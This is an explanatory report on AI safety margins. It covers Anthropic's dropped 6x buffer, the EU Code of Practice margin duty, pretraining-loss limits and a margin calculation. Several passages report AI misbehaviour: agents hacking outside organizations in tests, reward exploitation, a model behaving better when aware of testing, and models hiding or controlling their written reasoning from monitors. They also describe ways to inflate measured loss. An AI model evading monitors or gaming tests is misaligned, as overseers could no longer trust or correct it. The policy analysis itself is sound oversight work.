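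These figures are now mostly out of date. Developers have since built many of the techniques into their models, so testers should gain less by adding them again. But there are new ways to improve a model's performance, such as letting it reason at length before it answers.

Anthropic (2026) discloses on its policy updates page that some of its 2024 tests left out basic techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and choosing the best of several answers. The company thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. But by the 2023 estimates, either technique could be worth more than the whole 6x buffer on some benchmarks. That may overstate the problem, since Davidson and colleagues got much lower estimates for step-by-step reasoning from a different set of models.

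### A buffer for both kinds of growth

Suppose a company tests every time effective compute grows by a factor g, and that people later find improvements worth a factor h. With a buffer of B, the tests give a warning at D/B. A model just below that level triggers no warning, and the company can train it further, to almost g × D/B, before the next test is due. If the company releases the model then, later improvements can raise it to almost g × h × D/B. To keep this below D, B must be at least g × h.

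If a company tests at every 4x increase and the model later gains another 10x, the buffer has to be 40x. With Anthropic's 6x buffer, the improved model could have reached about 6.7 times the dangerous level (40/6). Even with continuous testing, a 6x buffer could not have covered a later 10x gain.

| Gain after the last test | Buffer needed with a test every 2x | Every 4x | Every 6x |
|---|---|---|---|
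| 1.5x | 3x | 6x | 9x |
| 5x | 10x | 20x | 30x |
| 10x | 20x | 40x | 60x |
| 20x | 40x | 80x | 120x |

In 2023, Anthropic wrote that higher safety levels might require a test at every 2x increase in effective compute, or a larger buffer to allow for progress in fine-tuning and elicitation. Testing twice as often halves the buffer needed, until most of the buffer covers later gains from fine-tuning and elicitation, which more frequent tests of the same model can't reduce.

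Assuming a 10x gain may be too pessimistic for a company that tests well. Anthropic's definition of level 3 already included whatever a model could do after extra work costing less than 1% of the cost of training it, using the best techniques known at the time. If the testers really use those techniques, the buffer has to cover only techniques discovered later. A company that runs its model on its own servers can also monitor how people use it, test it again every few months, and restrict it if it proves more capable than expected. Davidson and colleagues thought such monitoring could reduce the need for a buffer.

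None of this helps once someone has stolen the model or the company has published it, because other people can then keep improving it for years. An open model therefore needs a much larger buffer than one its developer can withdraw.

A drawback of a larger buffer is that a company must have its stronger safeguards ready sooner. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it takes about 10 months to grow 6x and about 20 months to grow 40x, so moving from a 6x buffer to a 40x one would bring the deadline forward by about 10 months.

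### How the numbers disappeared

When Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024, it kept the 4x interval, lengthened the three-month interval to six months, and removed the 6x buffer. The list of changes at the end of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that testing every three months had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones, and that the science of testing was not mature enough for "confident predictions about the precise buffer" a model should have.

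By then Anthropic had missed some of its own requirements. It had finished its latest round of tests three days late, and in one domain it had relied on rough predictions instead of explicitly designing the tests to establish a 6x buffer. Anthropic considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving smoothly with scale, but said that numerical predictions might become necessary later.

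In place of the buffer, staff had to forecast informally how much further training and better elicitation would improve the results before the next round. They also had to argue that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in widely available techniques. If they could not, the company would treat the model as having crossed the threshold. This rule could be stricter or looser than the old buffer, depending on what staff found convincing.

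Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and the version from July 2026 has no compute interval and no numerical buffer. Anthropic instead publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also separately analyzes any model that is "significantly more capable" than earlier ones, but the policy does not define this as a ratio.

| Policy | Test after compute growth of | Test after fine-tuning progress of | Buffer |
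|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4x | 3 months | 6x |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6x (an aim) | 3 months (an aim) | 6x or 3 months |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4x | 6 months | Informal forecasts |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No fixed ratio | No fixed interval | No number |

When it announced the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them was not strong evidence that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. As further reasons for the rewrite, it said that governments had done little about AI safety and that one company might be unable to provide the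 strongest safeguards alone. It also feared that if it paused while its competitors carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Google DeepMind loosened its test interval in version 2.0 of its framework, in February 2025. It now intended to test its most powerful models "regularly", and to test any model that might show an exceptional jump in ability. It kept the early warning tests and gave them an "alert threshold". In a post about version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, which amounts to keeping a buffer. In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some domains. An analysis of the update, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new levels but finds that the company still relies on its own judgment, with little outside accountability.

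Unlike the 4x rule, a calendar-based schedule allows more growth in effective compute between reports when progress speeds up. The July 2026 policy includes an illustration in which effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, or 81-fold if AI doubles the pace of progress. In the six months between two of Anthropic's risk reports, it would grow threefold at the normal pace and ninefold at the doubled pace. Ninefold growth is more than the old buffer. Anthropic's separate analyses of much stronger models should catch some of this growth, if staff recognize those models as much stronger.

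### Measurement and judgment

The argument against a numerical buffer is that nobody can measure effective compute well enough to use one. For the model fine-tuned on scientific papers, Davidson and colleagues used a curve-fitting method to estimate that the fine-tuning multiplied effective compute by 1,700 on one set of math problems, 67 on a set of university science questions, and 5 on each of two easier tests. The geometric mean of the four estimates is about 41, but it drops to about 12 without the first test. They thought some of their highest estimates were implausible. Still, a company that had to report one number would need to decide which tests to include, and that decision could matter more than whether the buffer is 6x or 12x.

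A number that the tests don't support can also be falsely reassuring, like the safety factor of three that NASA officials saw in the Shuttle's O-rings. Anthropic had stated a buffer of 6x, but at least one set of its tests was not designed to provide it. The company was right to say so, and it was reasonable to remove a claim it could not support.

But uncertainty about the size of a buffer is normally a reason to make it larger. Aircraft engineers have used a safety factor of 1.5 for 90 years without agreeing on exactly what it covers. A rough number is useful partly because people can check whether a company has kept to it. Anthropic had promised a 6x buffer, so it could report in 2024 that it had fallen short. Its policy has had no such number since the rewrite, so outsiders would find it hard to notice if the buffer shrank from one model to the next.

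If a policy doesn't give a number for how far a model must be from a threshold, people at the company that wants to release the model decide whether it is far enough. Under Anthropic's July 2026 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that safety work can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". The decisions are also becoming harder. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

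Judgment has sometimes led companies to be cautious. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on its level 3 safeguards for new models even though it was not certain they were needed. But it later described the cost of those safeguards as reasonable, so the decision is weak evidence of what it would do if caution meant a long and expensive pause.

A number in a voluntary policy is also weak protection. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise its commitments, although people easily got the impression they were binding. Anthropic removed the 6x buffer through its normal process for changing the policy. A buffer would be harder to remove if someone outside the company had to approve the change, and the EU's Code of Practice has since made a safety margin one of the obligations its signatories have to a regulator.

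Companies could also publish the estimated buffer as a range, to avoid claiming they know it precisely. They could choose the tests and how to weight them before training a model, and list the later improvements the buffer is meant to cover. For the fine-tuned science model, a range of 5 to 1,700 would have been more informative than an average of 41.

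## The safety margin required by the EU Code of Practice

AI companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must include a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. The Code gives no number for this margin, whereas aviation rules require a wing to withstand 1.5 times the highest load expected in service. Each company chooses its own margin and explains it to the AI Office, mostly in private. OpenAI and Anthropic have sometimes treated a model as dangerous because they couldn't rule out that it was. That approach depends on tests that models can still fail, and such tests are becoming scarce.

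Signing the Code is voluntary, but regulators presume that a company that follows it also complies with the AI Act, according to CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University. Tech Policy Press lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

### Measure 4.1

Measure 4.1 of the safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in full, requires a safety margin. A signatory divides each major risk into tiers by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond what the company's model has reached. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, describes one such tier in an example framework for companies to adapt. A model reaches that tier if it succeeds half the time on machine learning projects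 that take an expert at least eight hours.

The company then compares its model with the tiers, allows for a margin, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, or soon won't be, the company must take measures such as restricting the model or strengthening its safeguards, and reassess the risk before going ahead. The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and account for changes in the source of the risk, weak assessments and failing safeguards.

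A model can become more dangerous after a company has assessed it, for example because users find better ways to prompt it. The company must repeat the full assessment before it releases a deliberate change that undermines its case for the model's safety. It must generally also repeat the assessment at least every six months for its most capable models. The safety margin therefore mainly has to cover what other people might discover between assessments.

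Tests can also miss abilities that a model already has. The Code suggests considering how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. If users had got two of a company's last five models to do something its testers had thought impossible, the company would find it hard to justify a small margin for the next one.

Safeguards can fail too. If a filter stops 99% of dangerous requests, an attacker who rewords a request 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one version through, assuming the attempts are independent. The margin should therefore depend on how persistent attackers are likely to be, as well as on the filter's average success rate. For a model that could help people make biological weapons, METR's example calls for thousands of hours of attempted attacks to confirm that no general-purpose trick gets past the safeguards.

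The Code doesn't give a method for combining these uncertainties into one margin. Its glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice or something more advanced. It defines "best practice" as what providers accept as working best. A company could therefore defend its margin partly by comparing it with its competitors' margins, although it mostly can't see them.

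METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) repeats the three uncertainties in nearly the same words and adds no number for the margin. The example company runs quick tests each time effective compute doubles, whereas Anthropic's old interval was a fourfold increase. METR doesn't present the draft as its own recommendation, or as enough to make the risks acceptable.

### Reporting the margin

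Under Measure 7.2, a company must give the AI Office a detailed justification of why a model's risks are acceptable, including "details of the safety margins incorporated". It must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and describe how it decided to proceed. For example, a company might write that its justification depends on the model being unable to plan a certain kind of cyberattack without expert help. If someone then got the model to plan one without that help, the company would have to update its report.

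The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, it can allow up to 15 more business days for the full version, but the company must still provide the justification and the details of the margin without delay.

CSET considers it critical that companies define their risk tiers in advance, so that they can't adjust their risk tolerance just before a release. This helps, although a company can still revise its tiers if it records the reasons and sends the AI Office the new version within five business days. The safety margin is easier to adjust, because the Code explicitly asks for details of the margin only in the report on a particular model. A company might therefore choose its size after seeing the test results.

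Outsiders will see little of this, because companies have to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks, and can remove sensitive commercial information. CSET regrets that this limits public scrutiny.

### What companies have published

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of its framework under the Code, commits the company to "appropriate safety margins" without specifying their size. OpenAI says it treats a single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and prompting may reveal more. Its one example of a margin is that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had.

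For harmful manipulation, the summary doesn't define a level from which to measure a margin. Manipulation is one of four risks that the Code requires every signatory to assess, along with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and cyberattacks. A company can use something other than capability tiers only for risks outside that list. OpenAI describes three tiers for each of the other three risks but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory" and prefers to monitor models after release. It may have a good practical reason, since manipulation is hard to test in advance, but the approach is hard to reconcile with Measure 4.1. The unpublished version might contain more.

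xAI, Musk's AI company, has numerical thresholds but doesn't specify how crossing one leads to new safeguards, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). A numerical threshold isn't a margin in any case, because a company still has to choose how far below it to act. Anthropic's own scaling policy has had no numerical buffer since 2024. Any of these companies could have given the AI Office a figure privately.

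### Acting when a threshold can't be ruled out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its level 3 safeguards, which included tighter security and filters against help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not concluded that the model had crossed the level 3 threshold, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. In one trial, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used the model scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet. Anthropic kept the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, at level 2.

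The trial is good evidence that the model helped with planning, but it doesn't show that anyone could have carried out the plans. Anthropic chose not to wait for clearer proof and accepted that it might be restricting a harmless model.

OpenAI made a similar decision that July about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse websites and carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI's threshold was the ability to help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent had reached it, but turned on the corresponding safeguards as a precaution.

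This practice implies a margin whose size depends on the quality of the tests. Suppose a company's best estimate of a model's ability is x, but the true value could be up to u times as high. The company can rule out that the model has reached a threshold K only while u × x is below K. It must therefore act once x reaches K/u, which gives it a margin of u.

One measure of ability is a model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. If a company sets its threshold at 40 hours, it has to act at these estimates:

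| How far the true value could exceed the estimate | Estimate at which the company must act |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 27 hours |
| 2 times | 20 hours |
| 5 times | 8 hours |
| No known limit | Any estimate |

Unlike a fixed factor, this margin widens as the tests get less precise, so a company that wants a smaller margin has a reason to improve its tests. The margin also depends on the confidence level the company chooses. A company that requires 99% confidence will act much earlier than one that requires 80%, and OpenAI's framework doesn't specify a level.

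### When models pass almost every test

A test can put an upper limit on a model's ability only if the model fails part of it. If a model solves 5 of 50 tasks, its true success rate on tasks of that kind is probably below about 22%, so its developer can be fairly confident that it wouldn't solve half of such tasks. If it solves all 50, researchers call the test saturated, and the developer learns that the model is at least that good but not how it would do on harder tasks.

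METR had this problem in early 2026, when it estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a 95% confidence range that extended up to 60 hours. The range was wide because the model succeeded on more than 80% of the tasks, which left few hard enough to show the limit of its abilities. A company with a 40-hour threshold would have had to treat the model as having crossed it, even though the best estimate was less than a third of that.

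Once a test is fully saturated, the last row of the table applies. A company that strictly followed the rule would have to treat every threshold as crossed, including thresholds that call for safeguards it doesn't yet have. Opus 4.6 had saturated the tests Anthropic had used for earlier models, but Anthropic still judged it to be below the threshold for automating AI research. It had asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully replace an entry-level colleague working remotely, and they said it couldn't.

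The researchers knew the model well, so their answers are some evidence, but they worked for the company that wanted to release it. A survey also doesn't produce a margin in any unit that a regulator could check. The safeguards for more advanced abilities are likely to cost much more than those Anthropic turned on in 2025, which makes it more tempting to settle the doubt by judgment.

Harder tests would restore an upper limit for a while. But measuring how long people need for 50 new 32-hour tasks, with two experts trying each task, would take 3,200 hours of expert work. A stronger model might pass most of the tasks soon after the test was ready.

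### The AI Office since August 2026

The AI Office's enforcement powers are in effect, but it prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, according to the European Commission (2026). It had already held such talks with companies over the previous year, and it keeps its formal powers for cases where these talks aren't enough.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers. Companies whose models pose systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55 of the AI Act, which include assessing and reducing those risks. The answers could cover safety margins.

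OpenAI and Anthropic also received requests about incidents that summer in which their AI agents hacked outside organizations during tests. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said the requests covered issues such as "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarizing Euronews, reports that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that formal investigations might open that month or in January.

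An investigation could produce the first official view on whether a company had left a large enough safety margin. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. But the AI Act exempts research activities, and legal experts doubt that it applies to models still in testing. The Code is broader, because Measure 4.2 applies to decisions about developing a model as well as releasing it. The AI Office has apparently not said publicly how large a margin should be.

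### A duty without a number

The main argument for leaving out a number is that the risks the Code lists can't all be measured in the same unit, so any single number would be arbitrary for most of them. A sixfold buffer in effective compute makes some sense for an ability that improves steadily with scale, but not for a filter that attackers may learn to bypass, or for manipulation, which companies can barely measure.

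The drawback is that whenever the AI Office thinks a margin is too small, it has to show that the company misjudged its own model, which the company knows far better than a small public office does. Companies also have little reason to be more cautious than their competitors when nobody can see the difference.

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Deepika Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, recommend building an adequate margin into the threshold itself, and setting thresholds that are good enough now instead of waiting for better data. Under the Code, by contrast, a company can set its tier at the point where it thinks the danger begins and apply the margin later, when it judges a particular model. The Berkeley approach is easier for outsiders to check, because companies tend to publish their thresholds but not the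 reasoning behind each decision. But it doesn't settle how large the margin should be, and a company that used both methods would have to avoid counting the same margin twice.

The AI Office could get much of the benefit of a fixed number without imposing one. It could ask each signatory to choose a numerical margin for each risk before testing begins, in whatever unit suits that risk, such as hours of expert work or a ratio of compute. Since it receives every signatory's reports, it could compare the margins and ask a company with an unusually small one to explain why. Publishing the range of margins without naming companies would also give signatories a best practice to follow.

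## Limits based on pretraining loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Loss falls with better pretraining methods as well as with more compute, so those methods would not weaken a loss limit the way they weaken a FLOP limit. In December, Kaplan replied that loss leaves out much of what models gain from later training, and that a company could make its loss look worse while giving up almost nothing.

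### Why loss reflects better methods

During pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text by assigning a probability to each possible token. If it gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln p. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 10% gives 2.3. Researchers average this loss over text the model did not train on. Perplexity is e raised to that average, so they also call the average loss "log-perplexity".

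OpenAI measures its models on a sample of its own source code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a recent model about 0.76, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). If OpenAI uses the formula above, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, and the recent model about 47%.

Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP, finds methods that are six times as efficient, and then trains a second model with the same amount of compute. The second model will have a lower loss and be as good as one trained with the old methods on 6 × 10^25 FLOP. A regulator using a compute limit would have to estimate the factor of six and lower the limit to match, but a loss limit could stay the same. According to 机器之心, Kaplan agrees that loss is a much better guide to capability than compute, and most of the Claude models released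 in 2026 were below the American compute threshold.

Some older evidence suggests that loss is the better guide. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that models with the same loss performed alike even if they differed in size and amount of training data. But *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) found that the relationship between pretraining loss and performance on later tasks depends on the training data and the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Companies differ in both, so two companies' models may have the same loss but different abilities.

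### The case for a loss limit

Pachocki wants companies to commit to a series of limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would cross each limit only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having people or other models read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI with him, also want safeguards in place before each step up, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

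His best argument is that loss can give a warning about abilities nobody has thought to test. A company can't apply a capability threshold to an ability it has no test for, and models quickly saturate existing tests. Soon after OpenAI's staff switched to the model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-open mathematical problems began appearing one after another in a single chat thread. Pachocki expects more abilities that change the field between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be. He thinks something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027.

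The warning also comes early, because companies can measure loss before reinforcement learning, which may introduce dangerous behavior. They can track loss throughout pretraining, so they don't need a buffer for the time between tests. Anthropic needed one when it tested at every fourfold increase in effective compute.

OpenAI might not have long to prepare. Its strongest internal model had a loss of 0.732 in November 2026. If loss kept falling at the 2026 rate of about 0.156 a year, it would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months.

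The warning is vague, however. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who pointed out that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Researchers matched them up afterward. A company whose model is at 0.73 therefore has reason to expect new capabilities at 0.70, but no good way to tell whether they will be dangerous.

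### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines the results of many tests. The table gives some of the figures that 机器之心 took from his charts. Each company measured loss on its own data, so losses are comparable only between models from the same company.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
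| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. The three Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss, but their scores rose by more than 10 points. Much of the improvement at a given loss came from reinforcement learning.

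This is a strong objection to using loss alone, but a weaker one to Pachocki's proposal, which includes other measurements. He also concedes that loss doesn't reflect advances made after pretraining.

Pretraining loss failed to track capability for years. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over part of that period, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports, progress on the public capability index rose from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to 15 points a year afterward.

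In 2026, by contrast, loss began falling much faster without a comparable speedup in measured capability. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. According to 机器之心, the analysis put the plausible range at roughly 4 to 10 times and found no speedup of that size in the capability index. A given fall in loss has therefore come with very different gains in measured ability at different times, so it is hard to translate a loss limit into a capability limit.

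gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. This may explain the sudden change, and if so, the recent rate may not last.

Measurement problems may also be part of the explanation. OpenAI says its test sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new one splits text into longer tokens, each token is harder to predict, and an uncorrected figure would understate the progress between those models.

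### Making the loss look worse

A company under a loss limit would want to inflate its model's measured loss. It could train the model to give 5% of its probability to meaningless tokens and scale down everything else to match. This would raise the loss by −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, so a model that would otherwise have a loss of 0.70 would measure 0.75. The company could then block those tokens when running the finished model, which would be just as capable. This would hide about four months of progress at the 2026 rate.

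Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, give a more extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026). A model that never writes the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its loss on any text containing a Z is infinite, which an auditor would notice immediately.

Kaplan lists methods that would be harder to call cheating. Developers usually shrink a model's updates toward the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. They could change how they do this, add a second training goal, or use a type of model that doesn't predict one token at a time. A mismatch between the format of the test data and the training data would also raise the loss. These changes needn't make the model worse after reinforcement learning, and some might be good engineering, so an auditor could struggle to tell whether a company had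 broken the rules.

Customers don't choose models for their low pretraining loss, so a company gives up almost nothing by making the loss worse. Nvidia, by contrast, had to make its chips slower to fit under the American export limits. A company that wants a low score on a capability index has to make its product worse or lie about how capable it is. Kaplan thinks auditors could catch the lie more easily, and once a model is on sale, anyone can run the tests again. But only the company can test its internal models, unless it lets auditors in.

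Larsen and colleagues think competent auditors could deal with much of the problem by reading the training code and data. The auditors could also briefly train the model further to see whether its loss quickly drops. But this might not work if the company had chosen data whose effects were hard to undo.

### More reinforcement learning

A limit on pretraining would also give companies a reason to do more reinforcement learning. They could take a smaller model and train it much harder with reinforcement learning, or even move some ordinary text prediction into that stage. Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models may be good enough for a company to reach a superhuman AI researcher mainly through later training. That system could probably build still more capable ones despite the limit.

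Kaplan thinks this route is riskier. In reinforcement learning, a model practices in environments that reward success, and it may learn to exploit any flaw in the reward. Anthropic has thousands of these environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

Kaplan also published results for four Claude models that went through post-training in the same period. Lower scores on the company's automated audit mean less misaligned behavior:

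| Model, from weakest to strongest pretraining | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The scores suggest that models with stronger pretraining learn good behavior more readily. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary and notes that Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness that it was in a test, so it may have behaved better because it was being observed. The comparison also varies the strength of pretraining, so it doesn't test his main concern, which is whether heavier reinforcement learning is dangerous. To test that, Anthropic would have to train copies of one pretrained model with different amounts of reinforcement learning.

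Some evidence, however, supports Pachocki's idea of tying a loss limit to better monitoring. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. It also reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become somewhat harder to follow. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 could control its written reasoning on request better than earlier models. Kaplan replies that companies can build stronger monitors from the same pretrained models, and he still considers a limit on pretraining alone the greater risk. His conclusion is mostly a judgment, because nobody has published a direct comparison of the two risks.

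Companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods, as Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), summarizing Kaplan's reply. Larsen and colleagues worry that these methods would pile up unused, and that someone might steal them or a company might apply them all at once when the limit ended. They would also like a limit on pretraining research, but even without one they support Pachocki's proposal because it would provide more time and give companies a standard to improve on.

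### Kaplan's combination of measures

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and track three other things:

- the capability of the finished model, for example on the Epoch index
- its ability to evade monitoring
- how much AI is speeding up AI research, and how far people are still involved

On these measures, o3 would have counted as more capable than GPT-4.5. The first measure would also reveal a company's shift to reinforcement learning, but only after the company had trained the model. Loss is still the only one of the four that a company can measure before later training starts.

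Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, which would let them test internal models before release. Kaplan also supports a waiting period after a company trains a new frontier model, during which it would not use the model to develop more capable AI. Evaluators could use that time to measure what the model can do. Testing internal models matters because they can be well ahead of those on sale. Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on the index in November, about 7 points above Fable 5.2.

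The capability index also has a weakness, because it depends on tests that models may saturate. A company that used all four measures would still have to decide what to do when they gave different results. For safety, it could stop a model when any one measure reached its limit, but this would also stop a larger number of harmless models.

### What a margin in loss would have to cover

Lower loss means a stronger model, so a limit with a safety margin has to be higher than the loss at which danger begins. The margin is the difference between the two. It has to cover better reinforcement learning, which could make a model with the same loss dangerous a year later, but not more efficient pretraining, which already shows up in the loss.

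OpenAI's figures give a rough idea of how much that might take. From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose 22 points in about a year with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o with a loss 0.028 lower, and at that rate 22 points correspond to about 0.06 of loss. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the index rose 27.4 points while loss fell by 0.141, which puts 22 points at about 0.11. The 0.11 estimate is probably too low, since reinforcement learning also improved between those two models.

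Suppose models with a loss of 0.70 would be dangerous with the reinforcement learning methods of late 2026. To allow for another 22-point gain, companies would need a limit between 0.76 and 0.81. GPT-6.2 Astra, which is already on sale, has a loss of 0.761. These rates come from two pairs of models and may not hold at lower losses, but they suggest that a limit at 0.70 would leave less than a year's margin.

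A fixed margin in loss may also correspond to more capability as loss approaches its floor, the lowest value any model could reach. Nobody knows what that value is. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 13% of the loss that models can still eliminate if the floor is 0.30, and 38% if it is 0.60.

Companies measure loss on different data, so a limit based on loss needs either a wider margin or a separate value for each company. For example, a limit of 0.70 on OpenAI's data can't be applied to Fable 5.2, whose loss of 0.237 was measured on Anthropic's data. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily make a shared test set, which would put the losses on one scale. The margin would still have to allow for models that have equal losses but different abilities.

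A company can deliberately raise its measured loss by any amount, so no margin is large enough to cover manipulation. A loss limit therefore depends on auditors who can inspect the training run.

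## Calculating a margin from its separate uncertainties

A regulator can calculate the margin for a compute limit by estimating how much each factor could reduce it. Random errors can make the true margin larger or smaller than it looks, while other factors, such as algorithmic progress, only shrink it. The calculation can show how far uncertainty about D, the compute at which a dangerous capability first appears, should lower the limit, but it can't find D itself.

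### Random errors and steady drift

Margins are ratios, so they are easiest to work with as logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. A factor of 10 is one order of magnitude, a factor of 3 is about 0.48 and a factor of 2 is about 0.30.

Independent random errors partly cancel. Suppose one estimate is typically off by a factor of 3 and another by a factor of 2. Both will seldom be badly wrong in the dangerous direction at once, so multiplying them to get 6 is too pessimistic. The usual method is to square each error, add the squares and take the square root:

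√(0.48² + 0.30²) = 0.56

That is a factor of about 3.7. Drift doesn't cancel in this way. If methods will be six times as efficient by the next review, D will fall to a sixth of its present value, and the margin has to cover the full factor of 6. The whole calculation is then

log10(margin) = expected drift + z × combined random error

where z is the number of standard deviations the regulator wants to allow for. A z of 1.645 leaves a 5% chance that the margin is too small.

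The inputs below are illustrative, but the sixfold rate is the *Rosetta Stone* estimate and the factor of 1.3 is close to the European Commission's 30% tolerance.

| Source of uncertainty | Expected reduction in margin | Random error (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of D with today's methods | None | 3 times |
| Count of training compute | None | 1.3 times |
| Better tools and prompts after training | 3 times | 2 times |
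| Algorithmic progress, per year | 6 times | 1.5 times |

An error in the estimated yearly rate of improvement compounds. If methods improve ninefold a year instead of sixfold, the estimate is off by a factor of 1.5 after one year and 3.4 after three. A longer gap between reviews therefore increases both the drift and the random error.

| | Yearly review | Three-year review |
|---|---|---|
| Expected algorithmic progress | 6 | 216 |
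| Expected gain from tools and prompts | 3 | 3 |
| Allowance for random error | 9.8 | 19 |
| Margin needed | 176 | About 12,500 |

If the best estimate of D is 10^27 FLOP, the limit should be about 6 × 10^24 with a yearly review and 8 × 10^22 with a three-year one.

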